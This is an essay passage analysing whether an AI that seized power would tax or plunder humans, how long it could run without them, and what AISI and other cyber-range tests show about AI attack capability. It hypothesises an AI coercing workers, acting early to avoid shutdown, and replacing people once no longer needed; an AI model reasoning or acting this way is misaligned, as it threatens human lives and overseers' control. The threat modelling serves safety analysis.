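In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Mancur Olson (1993) asks why rulers provide any government at all. He describes Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily and used his army to suppress bandits, including a large band led by a man called White Wolf. Most people there seem to have preferred Feng to White Wolf, even though Feng stole from them continuously and White Wolf would soon have moved on.

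Olson's explanation is that a *roving bandit* takes everything he can carry because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves, so people have little reason to produce. A *stationary bandit* keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share. His subjects keep the rest, so they work and save, and over the years he collects more than he could by plundering. He will also pay for things that raise their output. If he gets a third of any increase in national income, he gains by spending another dollar on public order or roads as long as it raises income by more than three dollars. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

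The rancher still takes as much as he can. Above some tax rate people produce so much less that revenue falls, and Olson's ruler chooses the rate that brings in the most. Finding it takes surprisingly little knowledge. Suppose an economy would produce 100 if nobody taxed it, and that output falls by one for every percentage point of tax. Revenue at a tax rate t is then

100 × t × (1 − t),

which peaks at 25 when the rate is 50%. At 40% or 60% revenue is 24, so a ruler who is ten points out loses only 4% of his income. He can also find the peak by changing the rate and watching what comes in. His subjects suffer much more from his mistakes, because they keep 36 at the lower rate and 16 at the higher one.

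Spending the money well is harder. Olson quotes a villager in southern Italy who favoured monarchy because a king owns his country and will fix its problems, as a homeowner fixes faulty wiring. Ownership gives the king a reason to fix them, but he still has to find out what they are.

Olson also assumes that the ruler wants revenue and expects to stay. A ruler who expects to fall soon does better to confiscate any asset worth more than the tax he could collect on it before then. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) doubts that real stationary bandits behave like profit-maximisers, citing Stalin and Mao. Stalin's grain seizures starved millions of people he could have gone on taxing.

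### What Germany took from its neighbours

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, compared several twentieth-century occupations and concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. His most striking case is Nazi Germany's occupation of western Europe. His conclusion contradicted the earlier view of many scholars that conquering a modern country could not be profitable, because a nationalist population would strike, sabotage machines and work slowly.

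About half of what Germany extracted from western Europe came from France, by Liberman's estimate. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, give the French payments for each year:

| Year | Payments (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (from June) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
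| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (until liberation) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

These shares are rough. Official GDP leaves out the large black market, which makes the burden look heavier than it was, but the payments leave out goods that the Germans seized.

The Germans demanded 400 million francs a day at first, and left the French government at Vichy to raise the money. About 30% of Vichy's total spending came from taxes, 36% from borrowing and 34% from newly created money. The Germans then spent their francs in France, at an exchange rate they had set heavily in their own favour. Being paid in money spared them a lot of investigation. A buyer with enough francs doesn't have to know which workshop has an idle lathe, because the owner has a reason to come forward. To some extent Germany was relying on French markets instead of planning, although price controls and rationing soon interfered with them.

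The Germans needed some idea of how much France could pay. Their first demand brought in more francs than they could spend, and in May 1941 they reduced it to 300 million a day after France protested and offered shares in Polish and Balkan companies. A Nuremberg trial transcript published by PHDN mentions a German central bank study, dated 7 December 1942, on whether to raise the charge again. Eight days later it rose to 500 million. Hayek's objection to statistical totals matters much less here, because a ruler needs little more than totals to set a levy.

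Other countries paid too. According to Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War*, France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered only about a tenth. Funds from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. Overall, Liberman estimates that an unwilling subject country is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally, according to *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996).

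Some of the conditions behind these figures were particular to the time. France was rich, so there was a lot to take. Its leaders also thought cooperating was the lesser evil, and some hoped to secure a good place for France in a German-run Europe. Liberman adds ruthlessness as a condition. He thinks the German occupation of Belgium in the First World War and the first phase of the Franco-Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 failed to pay because the occupiers were not harsh enough.

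But harshness can also destroy what the conqueror came for. Germany expected Ukraine to supply it with grain and minerals. Priemel argues in *Occupying Ukraine* that the plans were flawed from the beginning, and that racist repression and mass murder were both a means of exploiting the country and an obstacle to it. Even in France, the Germans reduced production by taking people instead of money. By 1943 about 1.4 million French prisoners of war and civilian workers were in Germany, roughly a tenth of the French labour force. The German labour draft also drove many Frenchmen into the resistance. Albert Speer, who wanted the goods, eventually protected workers in selected French factories from the draft.

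Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, points out that Liberman could study only conquered countries. A population that resists invasion fiercely would probably resist occupation too. If Germany had conquered Britain, it might have found the British much harder to exploit than the French. Brooks also doubts that the Soviet Union profited from eastern Europe, the longest of Liberman's cases. In 1988 a report to the Soviet premier put the annual subsidy to its eastern European allies at $17 billion.

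Alex Danchev, reviewing Liberman in Times Higher Education, objects that he defines profit too narrowly, because conquest provokes other powers to join forces against the conqueror, as they did when they defeated Germany. An AI with no strong rivals left would not have this problem, and Liberman thinks that without the Allied armies "occupied Europe might still be working for the Nazis today". That is possible, but four years of occupation is too short to show it. The French economy was shrinking quickly, and taking more than half of official GDP in a year looks more like what Olson expects of a ruler who may not be there much longer.

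### The power to hurt

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguished taking something by force from making someone hand it over, which relies on what he called the *power to hurt*. A soldier who seizes a miller's flour still doesn't know how to keep the mill running. But by threatening to burn down the mill unless flour arrives every week, he can make the miller use that knowledge to supply him. The soldier doesn't need to know anything about milling to burn down a mill.

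Schelling was writing about diplomacy and war between states, but his idea applies just as well to a ruler and its subjects. A ruler's power to destroy could partly make up for not knowing how to govern. For example, an AI that could cut off a city's electricity might be able to make the city's engineers maintain its data centres even if the AI didn't understand all of their work.

Threats still require some local knowledge. Schelling noted that whoever makes a threat has to know what the victim values and fears, and that the victim has to understand which behaviour will bring the harm and which will prevent it. The victim must also believe that obeying will help, since a miller who thinks soldiers will probably burn his mill anyway has little reason not to hide the flour.

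The same point limits threats against workers whose work is hard to check. Suppose a worker gains g by working badly, for instance because he is tired or hates the regime. The ruler punishes bad workers with probability p and, by mistake, good workers with probability q. If the punishment costs the worker L, he does good work only when

(p − q) × L > g.

If the ruler punishes 30% of bad workers and never punishes a good one, the punishment L has to be a little over three times the gain g. But a good worker may miss his quota because a supplier was late, and a ruler who doesn't know that will punish him too. If this happens to 25% of good workers, the gap between p and q is only five percentage points, and the punishment has to be more than 20 times the gain. Harsher punishment can make up for some ignorance, but if the ruler can't tell good work from bad at all, p equals q and no punishment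 is harsh enough to work. The harshest punishments also kill or disable the people whose knowledge the ruler wanted.

Scherner and White report an estimate that clandestine production in the occupied Netherlands amounted to 20–25% of farm output. Vichy tried to catch unrecorded trade by requiring cheques for payments above 3,000 francs, but the black market continued. Still, Scherner and White conclude that hidden production did not greatly impede the occupiers.

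The evidence also suggests that working badly achieved less for resisters than one might expect. German wartime surveys usually put the productivity of French workers in Germany at 80% to 100% of the German level, although racial prejudice may have influenced the surveys. Liberman attributed the economic decline in occupied countries to shortages of raw materials, not to open or passive resistance.

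A foreman could measure much of this work by counting tonnes of coal or finished engines. But if an engineer told to invent a better engine has no good ideas, nobody can prove that he was holding back. Brooks argues that the shift towards knowledge-based economies is one reason that conquering an advanced country is less profitable than it used to be. An AI might be able to check more kinds of work than the Germans could, by reading every invoice and watching every production line. But it would then be gathering much of the local knowledge that the threats were supposed to make unnecessary.

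### Would an AI tax or plunder?

If an AI had gained control, however it did so, would it behave like Feng or like White Wolf? *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies Olson's reasoning to a misaligned AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants as much zinc as possible to make paperclips. Humans produce the zinc. In the paper's version of Olson's case, the AI is too strong for anyone to punish, it has no rivals, and humans have nowhere to flee.

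In each period the AI can buy zinc, tax it or steal all of it. It never buys, because taxing gets it zinc for less. To compare the other two options, Thompson uses four quantities:

- S is what the AI gets in the first period if it takes everything.
- T is what it gets in every period if it taxes, leaving people enough to make production worthwhile.
- s is what it gets in each later period after plundering, when people produce less.
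- δ is its patience, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit received a period from now.

Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ) to the AI today, and plundering is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left-hand side is the fall in the AI's income after plundering, discounted by one period. The right-hand side is what the AI gives up now by taxing.

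Suppose S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5. The AI then taxes if 95δ ≥ 70, or when δ is at least about 0.74. At a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and plundering is worth 145. At a δ of 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and plundering is worth 105.

If a period is a year, 0.74 is a low threshold, since even an AI that valued next year's zinc at only three-quarters of this year's would tax. Thompson expects an AI to be very patient, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But δ also reflects the risk of losing power. An AI that cared equally about every year but saw a 30% chance each year of being overthrown would have a δ of 0.7, so it would plunder. Some safety researchers propose giving AIs only short-term goals so that they have less reason to seek power, but Thompson warns that this could make a powerful AI more predatory.

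The AI also has to know roughly what these quantities are. It can learn T by trying different tax rates, but the only direct way to learn s is to plunder and see what is left. That might make it cautious about plundering, but hidden output makes taxing less attractive. If hiding reduced T from 30 to 24 and changed nothing else, δ would have to be at least 0.8 for the AI to keep taxing.

Taxation in this model could be brutal. Thompson treats slavery as a form of taxation in which the AI gives people food, healthcare and education if these raise their output. But he thinks the AI might commit to a fixed tax schedule, because people who trust the schedule will produce more. This resembles Schelling's point that obedience has to bring some benefit.

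Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could respond by producing just enough to live on, and a reasonably patient AI would then have to pay in advance for anything more. But his AI can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them. If it could also hurt them, it could order each person to produce a surplus and punish those who refused. Most people who faced that threat on their own would probably give in.

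### Are people worth what they use?

All of this assumes that T is larger than s, meaning that the AI gets more from people while they work for it than it would after ruining them. Thompson justifies this by *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain by dividing up work even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an hour of the AI's computing time can produce either 10 units of zinc or 1,000 units of engineering design, while an hour of human work can produce one unit of either. The AI gives up 100 units of design for each unit of zinc it makes, while a human gives up only one, so the AI should do the engineering and leave the zinc to humans.

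This is correct, but it assumes that an hour of human work uses no resources. Comparative advantage shows who should do which job when everyone is already there, not whether everyone's work is worth the resources they use. Olson himself says hunting and gathering bands had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own subsistence to make guarding him worthwhile.

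Humans farm nearly half of the world's habitable land and use energy at an average rate of more than 2,000 watts per person. An AI that wanted energy could have a use for that land, because crops typically store around 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, whereas a solar panel turns about 20% of it into electricity.

Thompson's inequality can take account of this if s includes whatever the AI could produce with people's land and energy once they were gone, after the cost of replacing them. With S and T still at 100 and 30, the patience it needs rises quickly:

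| Income in each period after plundering (s) | Patience needed for taxing (δ) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | No value below 1 is enough |

In the last row, an AI's patience no longer protects people, because an AI that cares about the distant future gains even more from replacing them than an impatient one does.

Something similar happened to horses. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about three million by 1960. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in some kinds of work after tractors arrived, but on most farms that work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

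Thompson answers that an AI's processing power would be too valuable to use on mundane jobs. That holds while processing power is scarce. If the AI could build another computer and another robot whenever it needed them, producing a unit of zinc would require only the resources needed to make and run those machines. People would then be worth keeping, to the AI, only if they could do the job with fewer resources or had knowledge the machines lacked.

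So the knowledge problem may give humans some protection after a takeover, even if it can't prevent one. The more an economy depends on things that only people know, the less an AI could produce without them, which keeps s low. But Thompson's quantities are fixed, and in practice they would probably change. People who worked under close observation for years would supply the data needed to replace them, much as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect firms to turn a café manager's knowledge into something headquarters can copy. A patient AI might therefore tax people while it needed them and get rid of them later.

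Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution. He also thinks humanity could perhaps bribe it to stop. The worse the harm, the more people would be willing to pay. But they would have to own something the AI wanted and could not take, and nobody could make it keep the bargain.

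## Could an AI keep itself running after humans were gone?

An AI that needed nothing from humans would have no economic reason to keep them alive, but every AI today depends on people to generate its electricity, repair its data centres and make its chips. RAND listed the ability to operate without human maintainers as one of four requirements for an AI that set out to cause human extinction. Meeting that requirement would take both machines and knowledge, and much of the knowledge would disappear with the people who had it.

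### Everybody falls over dead

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI might kill everyone, wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". A researcher at AI Impacts replied in the spring of 2023 that the AI would then probably have lost too, because in a society like the present one nobody would be left to maintain it and it would stop running.

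An AI would still need electricity and working chips. Data centres draw their power from a grid with many parts that can break, and people run the power stations and make the spares. AI runs mostly on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which AI Impacts says last about five to seven years. Advanced GPUs come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with steps spread across the world and each dependent on a few key firms. Engineers at these firms learn much of what they know through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found that knowledge hard to copy.

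The post then answers four objections, one of which is that the AI might work all this out for itself. AI Impacts accepts that it might, but says the AI could not be confident without practice, so it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as a person's would help, but repairing a transformer also takes skills that most people lack.

AI Impacts thinks people would notice if an AI practised keeping itself running before humans were gone, because it is much easier to see that an AI is making semiconductors than to tell whether it is lying about its goals. But this argument holds only if the AI has to practise in secret. If chip makers and power companies gave it the work to save money, its practice would look like ordinary business.

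The AI might also force or persuade skilled people to keep working until it had learned what they know. AI Impacts grants this too, but points out that the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, in many countries. That seems significantly harder than winning over a small group it chose.

The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that the scenario assumes an AI with long-term goals, and it would have to survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seize everything. The post admits that some humans kill others and then themselves, so the danger remains. An AI could also kill people because it wrongly believed that it could run the grid without them.

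So the argument gives a far-sighted AI a reason to wait but doesn't show how long. A commenter on the post makes this complaint. They agree that the AI would need people for more than zero days, but think the post overstates the AI's difficulties because it includes no serious attempt to solve them from the AI's point of view.

### One AI, a solar panel and two robots

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that after very little preparation, AIs could wipe out humans and then rebuild until they were running the world on their own.

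In an online exchange, Byrnes gave a deliberately minimal example. All humans die at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, which runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. When the robots find another chip and another panel, there are two AIs. When they build a third robot from scavenged parts, the work speeds up. Chips are lying around in houses and data centres, solar panels last about 30 years, and one robot can repair another. Byrnes grants that it would be a long time before the AI could make new chips, but it only has to learn how before the old ones run out.

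Byrnes's opponent had argued that without people, power stations would break down within weeks or months and the grid would collapse within days. He supported this with two posts from internet forums, so the timing is uncertain. When Byrnes pointed out that his AI did not use the grid, the opponent agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

The AI would still run into practical problems. Byrnes mentions that home solar panels in his area shut down when the grid does. He thinks, probably rightly, that a resourceful engineer could get round this with car batteries and wire. The AI would also need about five panels to run its own chip, because a gaming GPU can use 300 watts or more, while a rooftop panel rated at 400 watts might average 60 over day and night, summer and winter. It would need more panels to charge the robots. None of these problems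 is very difficult, but there would be hundreds of them and only two robots to do the work.

A simple model shows why the number of robots matters. Suppose each robot builds b new robots a year on average, and breaks beyond repair at an average rate of f times a year. If b is larger than f, the robot population tends to grow, but a few early accidents could still end it. Starting with n robots, the chance that the population eventually dies out is

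(f/b)ⁿ.

If b is 2 and f is 1, two robots have a 25% chance of dying out, and ten have about a 0.1% chance. So an AI that started with the robots from one modern factory would be much safer than the one in Byrnes's example. But robots made from old car parts may be clumsier than the robots that built them. If b falls below f, the population will die out however many robots it started with.

The example also depends on how much computing power an AI needs. Byrnes guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a human could run on something like one gaming GPU. He expects this from a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet, and he acknowledges that most AI safety researchers expect language models to develop into superintelligence. Suppose the robots could collect 100 million chips. That would be enough for 100 million AIs to work on relearning how to run an industrial economy if each needed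 one chip, but only 10,000 AIs if each needed 10,000 chips.

### How long would the old chips last?

Suppose that GPUs last six years on average and that an old one is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. The share still working after t years is then e^(−t/6). Byrnes expects the AI to take much better care of its chips than people do, keeping them cool and free of dust, so the table also includes results for an average life of twenty years.

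| Years after the last delivery | Still working, six-year average life | Still working, twenty-year average life |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 78% |
| 10 | 19% | 61% |
| 20 | 4% | 37% |
| 30 | 0.7% | 22% |

Real chips may not fail in this pattern. If most wore out at about the same age, very few chips with an average life of six years would reach ten. But owners often retire chips that still work because newer ones do more with the same electricity, so the usual service life may understate how long a chip can run.

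If the AI starts with N chips, needs at least M of them to keep going, and the average life is L years, the time it has to learn chip-making is

T = L × ln(N/M).

If an AI has 100 million chips with an average life of six years and needs at least one million to keep running, it could last about 28 years. If it needs ten million, it could last about 14. Having ten times as many chips would add only about 14 years, whereas doubling their average life would double the total time.

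The formula assumes that every chip is ageing from the start. If spares lasted for ever in storage, the AI could run one million chips at a time, replace about 167,000 a year and make the stock last nearly 600 years. Stored electronics deteriorate, so the stock would run out sooner, but an AI that could manage with few chips might still keep running for a very long time.

The AI would face a similar deadline for every other part it can't make. Its robots need motors, bearings and batteries, and the first indispensable part to run out would stop everything unless the AI found a substitute. Substitution kept German factories going after the raids on Schweinfurt, and it would help the AI too.

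Byrnes thinks the AI could simplify chip-making. The most advanced factories print patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that are very hard to build. A beam of electrons can draw even finer patterns, and Byrnes says the equipment is far easier to make. But it is so slow that the AI might need millions of machines in warehouses covering a square kilometre. Human companies have to keep costs down, so they would never build this, but an AI with no competitors might. The AI would still need very pure silicon and the chemicals and pumps that go with it.

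A cautious AI would presumably prefer to wait until it had a working chip industry, but it might act sooner if humans were likely to shut it down or build a rival. Suppose it has a 60% chance of surviving alone if it acts now, and a 95% chance if it waits five years while companies automate their factories. Waiting is better only if its chance of getting through those five years is above 0.6/0.95, or about 63%, which corresponds to a risk of about 9% a year that it doesn't. If the risk is higher, the AI does better to act before it is ready, so its dependence on humans would protect them least when they were closest to stopping it.

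### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has proposed a way to measure this dependence. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a January post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) defines a self-sufficient population of AIs as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition covers the chips, power stations, factories and robots as well as the AIs.

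Whether an AI could keep itself running depends on what work people have already given to AIs. An AI might be clever enough to operate robots in a power station, but if humans were still doing that work when they died, it might not get robots there in time to keep the power on. Cotra, however, expects companies to hand over all the work of producing AI within a couple of years of AIs being able to do it, because automation would make it faster and cheaper.

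Cotra separates upkeep from growth. Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace their power supply and buildings. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient and fit more copies on the same chips. Later they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch chips on them. To keep growing for long, they would need new science to replace materials that became scarce, cope with pollution from their own industry and perhaps prepare for geomagnetic storms.

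Byrnes's two robots start with almost no industry, and whether they count as self-sufficient depends on whether they would eventually succeed, which is hard to judge in advance. Cotra herself expects an ambiguous period with many robots and only a few human workers, when nobody is sure whether the AIs could replace those workers.

A later Planned Obsolescence post describes how far away this still is. If people suddenly stopped all farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle. Cotra says that removing the humans from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100%. She uses *adequacy* for the first point at which machines alone can produce anything in a sector, however badly, and *supremacy* for the point at which output would rise if the humans left, much as a human partner now only slows down a chess computer. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and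 that AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power stations, will take longer. But she expects automated research to produce AIs that learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need.

In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, a 2024 paper by Yamakawa, gives a much longer estimate. It lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, such as self-repair and the supply of spare parts, and concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology, though human help could speed it up considerably. But Yamakawa got the difficulty ratings for these technologies by asking language models, so the paper is weak evidence either way.

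### How many people would it still need?

Lee, who applied Hayek's argument to AI takeover in 2023, disagrees with Cotra's forecast. The two debated it for the magazine Asterisk in 2026, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra again gave a better than even chance that within ten years AI could keep itself running without humans. Lee put the chance within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

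Lee relies mainly on his experience of writing about robots. Six years earlier he had visited a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunch at George Mason University. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere, and Lee can't say exactly why. He thinks that no good humanoid prototype exists yet, and that getting from one to 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Hands are a particular problem because picking something up without crushing it takes precise control of force.

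Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. She says companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and better AI could make them much more useful. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would make about 10 million a year after ten years and 100 million a year after a little over 13. She thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robots, so by this arithmetic her forecast is possible, provided the doubling starts now and never slows.

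Lee answers that the robots also have to keep working. He gives the example of a robot that must return to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If every robot broke down after a week of work and each repair took another robot two days, the robots would spend two-sevenths of their working time repairing one another. If each repair took more than seven days, they could not keep up.

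(Cotra also thinks that superintelligent AIs might skip robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines, partly modelled on living cells. Lee accepts that a sufficiently clever AI would probably think of something, but says it could take decades to develop.)

They also disagree about how many humans an AI would need before it became fully self-sufficient. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could tell them what to do, while millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because even if machines do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the other 1%. He thinks a society run this way would be technically possible at least a decade before robots could do everything, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

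Lee's argument is about the number of sites that need people. Suppose the AI's industry had 20,000 mines, factories and power stations, and each needed one person on duty at all times. With five people sharing each post in shifts, that makes 100,000 people, however simple their work. With only 1,000 people, the AI could run just 200 sites. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of the present economy making chips requires, which nobody seems to have worked out. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole process and count how many humans could die today without affecting the AIs. She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed now.

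The number of people needed matters because an AI that needed only a few thousand might be able to coerce them or find volunteers, which would be far harder with tens of millions. Cotra notes in her January post that an AI could use manipulation or coercion to become self-sufficient in secret, as the misaligned AI does in the scenario *AI 2027*. She also thinks AIs might take over and keep control while humans still did essential physical work. So self-sufficiency matters much more for extinction than for takeover.

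### What the technicians know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan, where many advanced chips are made, know which settings a particular machine needs to prevent a particular problem. Other industries have similar experts.

"Decades" is close to the 14 or 28 years in the chip calculation above, so the AI might or might not finish in time. But Lee's example combines local and tacit knowledge. Many of the machine settings may still be in the plant's computers after the technicians have died. The skill of hearing that a pump is about to fail would be lost unless the AI had already learned it.

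Cotra gives two reasons to think the AI would cope. Companies may already have trained it on this work, because automating it is profitable. Or it might learn well enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts there is much profit in replacing these particular workers. He suspects that factories have already automated most of the routine work and keep people mainly for when something goes wrong. Cotra replies that AI companies want far more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and that a shortage of trained people makes it harder to build factories elsewhere, so automating what those people know could be worth a great deal.

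Cotra's argument is fairly strong for chip factories but weaker for the thousands of less profitable suppliers behind them. When the interviewer, Clara Collier, raises this problem, Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would probably do the suppliers' work without special training for each job. That may happen, but her forecast then depends on a kind of robot that doesn't yet exist.

### Is this easier than governing?

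Much of the difficulty of governing an economy comes from having to find out what people want. An AI alone on Earth would have no customers, so it could close the farms, hospitals and clothing factories and use their motors as spare parts. Its needs would depend on its goals, but it would probably need far fewer kinds of things than people buy.

An AI might also have more reliable workers. Copies of one AI with the same goals would have little reason to deceive one another or work badly on purpose, and each copy could share what it learned with the others the same day. But copies that spent years apart doing different jobs might become less alike.

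The AI would still need local knowledge, because pumps would fail and rivers would flood. Making chips would require just as long a supply chain, unless the AI found a simpler way to make them. Like the plant in Hayek's essay, its chip factory would need roof tiles, and no market would supply them unless copies of the AI traded with one another.

The AI could be much less efficient than a government, though, and still keep running. If a government wasted nine-tenths of what its economy produced, its people would starve, but an AI on its own could waste that much and survive as long as it replaced every essential part at least as fast as the old ones wore out. To do that, it would have to know which parts were essential, and people often discover this only when a delivery fails to arrive. The AI could ask people or watch them work while they were alive, but afterwards it would have to find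 out by experiment, using up its old chips as it did so.

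## What do tests of current AI systems show?

Nobody has tested whether an AI can bring down a country or keep one running, but researchers have tested how well AI systems break into computer networks and run small shops. By the end of 2026, the best systems could reliably take over a fairly well-protected test network. In the published shop trials, which are older, AI systems often lost money or earned much less than they could have.

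This is only weak evidence that breaking things takes less knowledge than running them, because most of the shopkeeping failures had little to do with local knowledge.

### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 computers, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over all of it. The AI starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

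In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three.

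With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. But success on this network soon became common. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported that four publicly released models had finished it, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished it in one of ten.

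An attack in 32 steps is a chain of the kind Kremer described, in which one failure can ruin the result. So an intruder also has to get many things right, even if the damage at the end takes only one action. If an AI had a single try at each step and every step were equally hard, it would need to get each one right 96.3% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and 98.4% of the time to finish six. In practice, a model can often retry a step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that when a model stalls, its score doesn't show whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

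AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

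Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. Still, twelve straight successes are a big change from three out of ten on an easier network eight months earlier. The runs were also cheap, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

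AISI gave the models only an objective, so they had to work out how this particular network was arranged by forming guesses, testing them and combining what they learned from different machines. They acquired this local knowledge within a day or two. But local knowledge is unusually easy to acquire in a computer network. The facts are already in the machines, and an AI can run an experiment in seconds, whereas Edison had to make each filament before he could test it. A plotter trying to learn which colonel will stay loyal has neither advantage.

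### Simulated factories

AISI also has a simulated network, Cooling Tower, that includes industrial control systems, the computers that operate physical equipment. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview could not finish it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment. By May the newer version had finished it in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so.

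In October 2026 the American consultancy Booz Allen described a test of AI models on real equipment in its own laboratory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the equipment stood in for a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices, working controllers and a robotic arm. The models achieved all eight attack goals, and in the last test they took control of the arm and moved it. One run went from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models had to wait for human approval before taking any physical action.

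Booz Allen told the models which parts of the network to work in and gave them no engineering documents. In one test, a model's first change had no effect, so it investigated how the plant's software was set up and succeeded on its second attempt. This is some evidence that an AI can discover plant-specific facts after it has broken in. But Booz Allen sells security services and chose the goals itself. Moving an arm is also much cruder than Stuxnet's hidden damage to centrifuges.

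A study by the security company Frenos suggests what can go wrong when an AI can't inspect its target. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, Frenos had ten models write plans for attacks on water and power systems, and judged about 90% of the plans from the top three models workable. The models relied on information that Frenos supplied, but they still sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed they had access that they didn't have. A plan with these errors can look workable and still fail when carried out.

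In a real intrusion into several Mexican government organisations, the attacker used commercial AI to map networks and pick out a water system as a target, according to Help Net Security. There was no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

### What happens when somebody fights back?

The Last Ones has no defenders, and the AI pays no penalty for setting off an alarm. This matters more than it may seem. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability c of getting the attacker shut out for good. The chance of succeeding eventually is

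p / (p + (1 − p)c).

An AI that succeeds in 30% of attempts is certain to get in eventually if nobody notices its failures. If each failure has a 50% chance of getting it shut out, its chance of ever getting in falls to 46%, and if every failure gets it shut out, its chance falls to 30%. Real defenders might also interrupt an attempt that would otherwise have worked.

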